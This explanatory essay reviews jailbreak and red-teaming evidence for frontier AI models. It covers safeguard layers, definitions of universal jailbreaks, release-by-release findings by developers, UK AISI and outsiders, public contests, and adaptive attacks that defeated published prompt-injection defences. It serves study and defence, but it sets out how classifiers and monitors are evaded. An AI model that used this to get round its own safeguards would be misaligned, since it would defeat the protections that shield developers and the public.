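# What Persistent Jailbreaks Show About Adversarial Testing of AI Models

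## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and the question the record raises

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon or code for breaking into someone else's network. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, attack their own models before release to find jailbreaks and fix them. They also pay outside specialists and invite government institutes to do the same. Attacking a system on its defender's behalf to find its failures is called red-teaming. New jailbreaks still turn up, often soon after launch, and researchers disagree about what follows from that.

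According to Anthropic, most jailbreaks do little damage. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's post about its model Claude Fable 5, separates them into three grades. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway, because Anthropic sets its filters to block well beyond what is dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the grade that worries developers, is one technique that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

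The worry comes from how much help a serious attack takes. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on red-teaming at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a person can use again and again to get accurate, harmful information. A single toxic remark from a chatbot is no use to anyone planning an attack. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models that came out that July, the company makes the same point about hacking: useful help there runs to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for each one gets worse work at a cost that grows "exponentially". (Growth in proportion to the number of exchanges would be enough for the argument.)

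Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short piece of text to each request. The technique worked in every domain they tried.

Anthropic's draft rating scale for cyber jailbreaks treats breadth as only one of four factors in severity. The others are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A narrow technique can still score high if, for example, it reveals a single previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a similar rating (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

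### What an attacker has to get past

Safeguards are everything a developer puts in place to stop misuse. No single one is enough, so developers stack them and hope that they do not all fail on the same input. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its filters, so that the two are less likely to share a weakness.

The first layer of defense is the model itself. Refusal training teaches it to decline dangerous requests, including disguised ones, so an attacker has to present the request in a way that gets the model to comply. This layer can fail often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while the later Astra refused 91.5%.

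The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate automated check that can block a response regardless of what the model would have done. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one for the user's input and one for the model's output. To pass both, an attacker needs a request and an answer that both look innocent, and the answer must still be good enough to act on. These requirements can conflict, since a jailbreak may degrade the answer it extracts. That protection may not last. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites recent work in which the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

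A newer kind of classifier monitors the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI introduced such checks with GPT-5.6. While the model is writing, the classifier checks for activation patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If it detects one, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check judges whether the content is harmful, and the answer then either resumes or ends. An attacker therefore has to avoid triggering a signal that ordinary users cannot see. Timm and colleagues consider such monitors harder to evade than text filters in many cases, because the signal comes from the same computation that produces the answer.

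OpenAI also scans every conversation in two steps. A fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive topics and sends only those to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. An attacker can therefore get through by fooling either one. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the two steps together caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases, so about one in five of the cybersecurity cases got past this layer.

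Monitoring across conversations works more slowly, but it can be useful without blocking any particular answer. It looks for patterns that no single message reveals. Developing a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and each one that triggers a classifier leaves a record. Red-teamers can often fail repeatedly without consequences. When Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system in February 2025, it left the classifiers unchanged all week and noted afterwards that in real use it could investigate people who kept triggering them.

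Account enforcement targets the person using the model. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who can restrict, suspend or ban the accounts. It also reserves its most sensitive cyber and biology capabilities for users who have verified their identity or institution. An attacker has to keep an account in good standing, replace it whenever it is suspended or banned, or pass as a legitimate researcher.

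Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. An attacker who has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can simply remove the guardrails, and Davies reports much less progress in that case.

### Who searches, and how much they can see

Internal teams know the defences best and can start before anyone else has the model. Contracted specialists reuse their methods from one launch to the next. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI hired four private organisations, which began testing on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the system card was published. OpenAI fixed the problems they reported while testing continued. Government institutes are more independent of the company. UK AISI also tested the GPT-5.6 models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

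A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for failures they report. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that it had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype of its classifiers, and that nobody had found one. Bounties only reveal failures that people choose to report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found. Public competitions attract more participants, but with less expertise. The security company Gray Swan lists 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

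Automated attacks use computation in place of human effort. Some programs combine known tricks and send the results to a model without looking at its replies. Others adjust to the replies, which makes them adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or altered to target a particular defence. Adaptive programs do better against strong defences but cost far more to run. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, thinks humans are still better than automated search at spotting a pattern that will generalise, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview.

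These searchers also have different levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read the answers, as a customer would. Grey-box access also shows them some of the safeguards' inner workings. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, its safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier results. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights and internal activity, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it.

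A red team's level of access affects what its results mean. A jailbreak that a grey-box team finds in an afternoon might take an ordinary attacker far longer, but a grey-box team's failure to find one is stronger evidence that the defense works than a black-box team's failure would be. Feedback can matter as much as visibility into the system. In its 2025 demonstration, Anthropic gave participants an automated grader that told them whether an answer counted, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out.

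### Three tests for "universal"

Everyone agrees that a universal jailbreak works on many requests. How many, and which, is less settled.

Anthropic set the strictest threshold in the bounty on its prototype classifiers, where a technique qualified only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also considered whether a technique could be reused across questions. In the public demonstration, four entrants got all eight questions answered, but Anthropic judged only one of their techniques universal and another borderline. The borderline technique needed substantial changes between some questions, and its author had to feed in parts of one answer.

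FAR.AI uses a larger set of requests and doesn't require a technique to succeed on all of them. Timm and colleagues wrote 72 requests for each of five domains and count a technique as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of them, or 54, in any one domain. (Elsewhere they write "greater than 75%", which would make it 55.) They judge each domain separately because the threats come from different people; someone building ransomware is seldom also building a bomb. They first run smaller screens, on 8 requests and then 24, with a pass mark of half. All the tests take place in chat and none involve agent tasks, which are long jobs in which the model uses tools and takes many steps by itself.

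The qualifying threshold is stricter than it looks, because the automated grader that decides what counts as success missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human judges identified. If those misses were spread evenly across requests, a technique that worked on all 72 would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the grader missed 33%, the same technique would score about 67% and fail. The misses probably aren't spread evenly, but a count of zero in biology still deserves some caution.

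OpenAI tests jailbreaks in two stages. A technique first has to produce prohibited output on several examples. OpenAI then tries it on long agent tasks, including CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and counts how many an attacker could complete with every safeguard running. It also checks whether the jailbreak makes the model worse at the tasks. The best jailbreak from its automated search barely reduced performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. OpenAI specifies no pass mark for the second stage, but uses the results to decide what it most urgently needs to block.

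Suppose that two techniques, A and B, go through all three tests in a single domain, with these invented results:

| Test | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten set questions, all required | 8 of 10: fails | 10 of 10: passes |
| 72 requests, 54 required | 60 of 72: passes | 50 of 72: fails |
| Several short examples | passes | passes |
| 100 long agent tasks (the unguarded model solves 80) | solves 2 | solves 60 |

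Technique A is universal by FAR.AI's test but not by Anthropic's, and the reverse is true of Technique B. Both pass OpenAI's first stage. FAR.AI would not count B, even though it is the one that could be used to complete a real attack.

Ordinary probability can split results like this. A technique that works on 60 of 72 requests succeeds about 83% of the time. If each attempt were independent, it would have roughly a 16% chance (0.83¹⁰) of succeeding ten times out of ten. Over a long task, even a technique that gets past the safeguards on 98% of steps has about a 13% chance of lasting a hundred steps without a block. These figures are only a guide, because real failures cluster by topic and attackers retry. Still, "no universal jailbreak found" does not rule out techniques like A under Anthropic's rule, or B when FAR.AI reports it.

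Some jailbreaks work regardless of which test is used. UK AISI's red-teamers found one that made GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent settings, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Rival readings

On the pessimistic reading, testers cannot find the failures that matter. Davies's team had jailbroken every model it tried, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accept that some jailbreaks will probably always exist. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so finding no failures before launch mostly reflects which inputs the testers tried.

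The optimistic reading starts from the time a jailbreak takes. Davies also reports that his team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. If that continues, sustained search will find most of the serious failures and make the rest too time-consuming for many attackers, which is as much protection as locks and firewalls provide.

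Others doubt that the jailbreak record helps show whether a model has a hidden misaligned disposition, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions that does not appear in ordinary testing. A jailbreak depends on a user attacking the model, but a model could act on such a tendency without an attacker, so finding jailbreaks, or failing to find them, may reveal little about it.

The dispute matters because most evidence about the safety of AI models is behavioural, meaning that testers try inputs and watch what the model does. Jailbreak hunting is close to the best case for this method, because the searchers are paid, motivated and know what success looks like. Testing for hidden aims is harder, since nobody knows which input to try and the model may recognise the test. If searchers still miss important jailbreaks, behavioural tests for hidden aims look weaker, and the case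 for understanding a model's internals grows. If the search works well, developers might be able to rely more on behavioural testing, provided that success at finding jailbreaks is evidence that it can also find hidden aims.

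## Frontier releases: effort before launch and jailbreaks found

### From 2023 to early 2025

People wrote the first popular jailbreaks by hand and shared them on forums. In 2023 the main safeguard against them was refusal training, and developers trained against new tricks as they noticed them. That July, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their collaborators automated the search for jailbreaks. They ran it on open-weight models, whose internals they could see, and some of the resulting attacks also worked on commercial chatbots that they could only query.

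Governments also began testing models later that year. UK AISI started evaluating frontier models in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first published technical results, in May 2024, covered safeguards as well as the models' capabilities. By the end of 2024 it had also evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their deployment.

Anthropic publicly demonstrated its classifiers in February 2025. A few weeks later, Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* reported that the security company HiddenLayer had a single technique that worked on nearly every major model in use, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Claude 3.7 ran without those classifiers.

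### Every system UK AISI had tested

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It reports that the jailbroken systems' answers to prohibited requests were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

This shows that a skilled team could get past the safeguards, but not that doing so was easy. In the two biology tests that Davies described, it took ten minutes in one and more than seven hours in the other. The companies also worked with the institute and often gave it more access than customers get. For one test of its biology safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The "every system" finding therefore largely shows what invited experts can do, and many of the companies fixed the problems those experts reported.

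Despite the perfect score, the systems differed greatly in how hard they were to jailbreak. Some recent ones could be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Biology was usually the best-defended subject. Systems answered some malicious requests in other areas, or even within a defended one, without a jailbreak. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work a company had put into its defences and which systems it had chosen to protect.

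More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Each release therefore needs its own test, even when the new model is more capable.

The institute's run of successes continued into 2026. That February UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

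### GPT-5.5, April 2026

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. UK AISI had needed six hours of expert work to develop the universal cyber jailbreak mentioned earlier. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem, and the institute had not been able to verify that the final set-up worked when GPT-5.5 was released.

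Other outside red-teamers also attacked the cyber safeguards, including on long agent tasks. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. This was an easy test to pass, because OpenAI had already seen the attacks when it settled on that version. It did not publish how many jailbreaks there were or how many hours the testers spent.

The layered safeguards worked as intended for biology, whereas the cybersecurity jailbreak got through all of them. In biology, persistent experts could get the model itself to comply, but the second-stage monitor, the reasoning model that reviews flagged conversations, identified the high-priority jailbreaks.

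### GPT-5.6, July 2026

For the next release, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. An A100-equivalent hour is the computing that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train and run AI models, does in an hour. A thousand such chips would have needed about 29 days to do that much. The searches used several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which an attacking program improves by being rewarded for success.

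Before the last round of fixes, the model completed 10.0% of the CyberGym cybersecurity tasks using the best jailbreak from this search, with all safeguards running. This jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance, and with blocking switched off the model completed 83.0%, so the safeguards were stopping about seven in eight of the tasks it could otherwise have finished. After further fixes, the success rate fell to 0%.

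That zero applies to one attack. It shows that OpenAI blocked the attack it knew about, and perhaps some similar ones, but a different attack could still have scored above zero.

The four private organisations tested for more than a month with grey-box access. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before launch, but again doesn't say how much they found.

UK AISI's results look much worse for the defence. The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system after each set of reports. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

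By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. If a few people keep succeeding within hours of each repair, the repairs are probably too narrow, or at least were at that stage. OpenAI gives no CyberGym success rate for the institute's jailbreaks, so outsiders can't compare them directly with the one that reached 10.0%. Still, it is striking that the human team could readily find jailbreaks after 700,000 GPU hours of search.

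### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. A universal cyber jailbreak for Astra would therefore have been more useful to an attacker than one for any earlier OpenAI release.

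OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, estimates that one measured part of the automated search used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. This isn't comparable with the much larger figure for GPT-5.6, because it counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the programs attacking it. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers find more for the same amount of computing.

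OpenAI first replayed cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models. These no longer produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws, and systematic variations on established attacks also failed. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. It added mitigations, which it was still testing at launch, but did not publish how many new jailbreaks it found or how well they worked.

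Four private organisations attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria had changed since July, when a jailbreak could pass the first stage by producing prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, testers had to show that a jailbreak unlocked behaviour OpenAI meant to block, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the model retained, starting with part of ExploitBench. A technique that extracted some prohibited text but left the model too impaired to build an exploit might not have qualified. The new criteria sensibly focus on danger, but because they differ from July's, the count of zero in September can't be compared directly with the July findings to measure progress.

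Astra's refusals improved sharply. OpenAI tested the models, without classifiers or other outside safeguards, on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. The gap overstates the improvement because the attackers had been targeting the older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so the improvement was not limited to attackers used in training.

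A model with a high refusal rate can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber prompts, and at that rate it would have about a 41% chance of refusing ten independent attempts in a row (0.915¹⁰). Classifiers could still stop what the model let through. Because attackers can try repeatedly, OpenAI also runs a harsher test in which one unsafe answer in a series counts as failure. Astra improved on its predecessors on that test too.

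The gains were smaller for the cheaper models in the same family. GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. OpenAI released both on 22 September with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6.

Some requests also got through without a jailbreak. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave Astra's safeguarded version requests that the group thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers it did give were not necessarily dangerous, since SecureBio had earlier noted that unrefused answers vary a lot in risk.

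OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing for Astra includes no round by UK AISI, the team that had broken GPT-5.6 every time. By 26 October, UK AISI had published a post on Astra about unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, but none about jailbreaking it. Astra may well be much harder to break than GPT-5.6, but the most successful attackers in the record have not published a result that would show it.

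### What outsiders found after launch

FAR.AI ran the most systematic outside test, published on 29 July 2026 as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models that were already available. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

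The other two models were cheap to jailbreak. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks across the two models, some built from parts that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. These results do not apply to later Gemini models, which may have different safeguards.

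FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with UK AISI's success. By then, OpenAI had worked on UK AISI's specific jailbreaks, and FAR.AI was recombining known methods from outside. FAR.AI's search was also much smaller than OpenAI's. If an A100 rents for $1 an hour, OpenAI's 700,000 hours would cost $700,000, fifty times the $14,000 figure. FAR.AI's result is better evidence of what a low-effort attacker would achieve than of whether a universal jailbreak exists.

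Another kind of outside test counts individual failures, and it can find many jailbreaks without finding a universal one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attack on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining failures were more extensive than one would expect from the overall figures.

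Announcements of jailbreaks arrive faster than tests and are much harder to assess. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. According to Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails*, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards within hours and posted screenshots that seemed to show prohibited material in several high-risk categories. FAR.AI's test later that month did not check Pliny's technique, but it showed that the model was easy to break. Anthropic denied that a jailbreak claimed soon after Fable 5's launch was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

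On 24 July Pliny announced a universal jailbreak and named Claude Opus 5 as a target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has the same date, so if the claim was true, the jailbreak came on launch day. No one has publicly confirmed the claim. FAR.AI's leaderboard appeared five days later but did not include Opus 5, and UK AISI's posts through late October do not mention it.

To confirm the announced jailbreak, someone would have to run the technique unchanged on a fixed set of prohibited requests and have experts check the answers, because a screenshot can show only that one request got a response. Researchers have good reason not to publish a working technique, but they can share it privately with the developer or an independent tester. Until someone reports such a check, the announcement is weak evidence either way.

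Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a later model. This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. Struppek and colleagues, again outsiders, used a short text to get past the safeguards of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another newer release.

The table separates what developers and invited testers found before launch from what outsiders found or claimed afterwards. A dash means the tests and statements described above give no result.

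| Release | Effort before launch | Found before launch | Found or claimed by outsiders after launch | Fixes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AISI and other outside red-teamers; total not published | Universal cyber jailbreak, after six hours (UK AISI) | — | Several updates; UK AISI could not verify the final version |
| Claude Fable 5 (by June 2026) | Red-teaming; total not stated | — | Claim soon after launch, disputed by Anthropic; FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak | — |
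| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | — | — | Claim within hours; FAR.AI broke every domain it tested for $58 | — |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Over 700,000 GPU hours; four private organisations for over a month; several rounds by UK AISI | Internal jailbreak with 10.0% success; universal cyber jailbreaks in every UK AISI round, often within hours | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol | Internal jailbreak cut to 0%; private testers' finds mitigated; work on UK AISI's specific finds |
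| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | — | — | Pliny's universal jailbreak, unconfirmed | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 200,000 GPU hours in a partial count; four private organisations | New exploit-related jailbreaks found internally; none that qualified from the private organisations | — | Mitigations added, with testing still under way |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | — | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, per Anthropic | — | — |
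| Gemini 3.1 Pro (tested July 2026) | — | — | FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for under $300 | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | — | — | One short text raised compliance to as much as 99.4% | — |

An invited government team found the fast, well-documented universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before the public had access to the models. The best-documented breaks by outsiders after launch are of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the table has no figures for how hard their developers searched beforehand. It therefore contains no case in which a search of known size found nothing and an outsider then confirmed a universal jailbreak in the same model.

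That is partly because not everyone who finds a jailbreak publishes it. Red-teamers working for a developer can report theirs in a system card, and researchers like those at FAR.AI want their results known, but someone who wants to use a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. A jailbreak listed in the outsiders' column is therefore stronger evidence that a model's safeguards fail than an empty cell is that they work.

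## The view that outsiders reach failures defenders miss

The first argument for distrusting a developer's clean test result is that the developer has to block every route to a dangerous answer, while an attacker needs only one that works. If there are 200 possible routes and the developer has an independent 99% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all of them is only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on a large public contest, similarly argues that even a low attack success rate is worrying, because one successful attack can compromise a whole system.

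Outsiders also outnumber any internal team and differ from it in skill, language and motive. Rumman Chowdhury helped run a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. She argues that the public brings more diverse perspectives than a professional red team, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

A further premise is that defenders test against attacks they can already think of. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually test a new defence with a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that hasn't been adapted to that defence. Fixed lists go out of date. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), published attacks that were rebuilt by hand and run on newer models failed in all 40 tries.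 In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which now also covers Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fixed disguises worked in at most 0.2% of attempts, while the best adaptive search got harmful answers to between 5% and 9% of the requests, depending on the model. A developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have found almost no failures.

Together, these premises support the pessimistic reading of an internal test that finds no failures. Nasr and colleagues write that testing "cannot prove that a defense is robust"; the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

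The asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because with layered safeguards or long tasks the attacker is the one who has to succeed at every layer or step. The calculation with 200 routes also leaves out how hard each open route is to find. The view therefore depends on evidence that outsiders find failures insiders miss, and public contests are the obvious place to look for it.

### DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

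At the 2023 contest, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight companies' models over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of those conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, put the share at 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

Many of these successes were not jailbreaks in the sense used here. One of the 21 challenges was to get a model to do arithmetic wrongly, and judges accepted 76% of submissions. Another was to get it to invent a place, and they accepted 61%. They accepted only 20% of submissions for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. One familiar trick for overriding a model's instructions failed in all 580 attempts.

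The organisers concluded that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and that innocent users could trigger the same failures by accident. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces their summary. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about models that confirm users' misconceptions. The crowd's finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the crowd was better than expert testers at finding failures. Some companies had also entered research models with little safety training, and finding failures in those doesn't require a crowd.

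The 2024 event was a better test. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how the organisers moved away from one-off prompts that worked on several models and asked participants to report flaws in a single model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 people filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

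To win the larger prizes, participants had to show that the model failed systematically. Most reports did not pass the first stage of review, most often because they gave another example of a known kind of failure. Single jailbreaks were so common that the judges stopped paying the $50 prize for them after the first day.

OLMo's own safety staff sat on the judging panel, so its view of which failures were already known is fairly credible. Some findings were new, including a collection of jailbreaks that the safety programme had not accounted for. One participant, who had a background in policy research, noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting legal advice, and then showed the model giving it, sometimes wrongly. The developer changed the documentation. This is the sort of discovery we would expect if the diversity argument is right, since it drew on a different profession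 and took very little hacking. But McGregor and colleagues also suspect that they could judge every report only because the hackers had such similar experience. A hacker convention gives a developer many more searchers, but their backgrounds may not vary much.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan has run much larger contests, aimed at AI agents. Many of the attacks were prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Both attacks make the model do something its developer trained it not to do, but success at one is only indirect evidence about the other.

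In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a higher rate, 12.7%, because it divides by sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Participants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed. Attacks typed directly into the chat, which are the closest to jailbreaks, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for planted instructions.

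Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a later contest devoted to planted instructions. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks again succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

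Attempts on a model succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. This is consistent with the pessimists' view that the supply of failures is endless, but also with participants finding a few attacks and reusing them many times. Nobody was repairing the models during the contest, and a participant with one working attack could adapt it to scenario after scenario. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that such reuse explains why successes against some models sped up partway through.

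Participants also had an easier job than real attackers. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off their classifiers and filters, and it showed participants the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. The contest therefore tested the models more than the full set of safeguards around a product. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, writes in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests are valuable for showing what dedicated attackers can find against models that already resist known, fixed attacks. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

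A large group of outsiders can also find no failures. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. In Gray Swan's contest, Opus 4.5 had faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 each, so Irarrázaval's single scenario received nearly twenty times as many. Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers had also ended without a universal jailbreak. Adding people helps less than the view assumes if most of them lack the skill to find failures, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results.

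### Twelve published defences, retested

Nasr and colleagues tested the premise about familiar attacks by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection with methods tuned to each one. Most of these defences had looked nearly unbreakable in their original evaluations.

Attacks almost always succeeded against five of the 12 defenses. RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, let through 98% of attacks. Three others train the model itself to resist attacks. Of these, Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case tested, and MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time, though its developers had reported 2%. Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test to spot tampering, had originally missed almost no attacks, but the new attackers bypassed it in every case.

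For the other seven defenses, Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with an adaptive search on the same agent tasks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching help the model keep to the user's request, the next four are classifiers, and MELON runs the model a second time to check for outside influence. Each range covers four models, including MetaSecAlign.

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
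|---|---|---|
| None | 0–35% | 75–100% |
| Spotlighting | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| Protect AI | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | 0–35% | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | 0–33% | 56–90% |
| MELON | 0–23% | 71–95% |

The top row, which shows results with no added defence, may be the most informative. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Anyone relying on the fixed test would have concluded that the model needed no protection. PIGuard made the adaptive search less successful, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

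Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with cash prizes, which drew more than 500 people. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. The gap between the best person and the group is some of the clearest evidence for the value of a crowd. But it doesn't show that variety was the cause, because the group also had many more tries, and the automated search got only one run of up to 800 queries per scenario.

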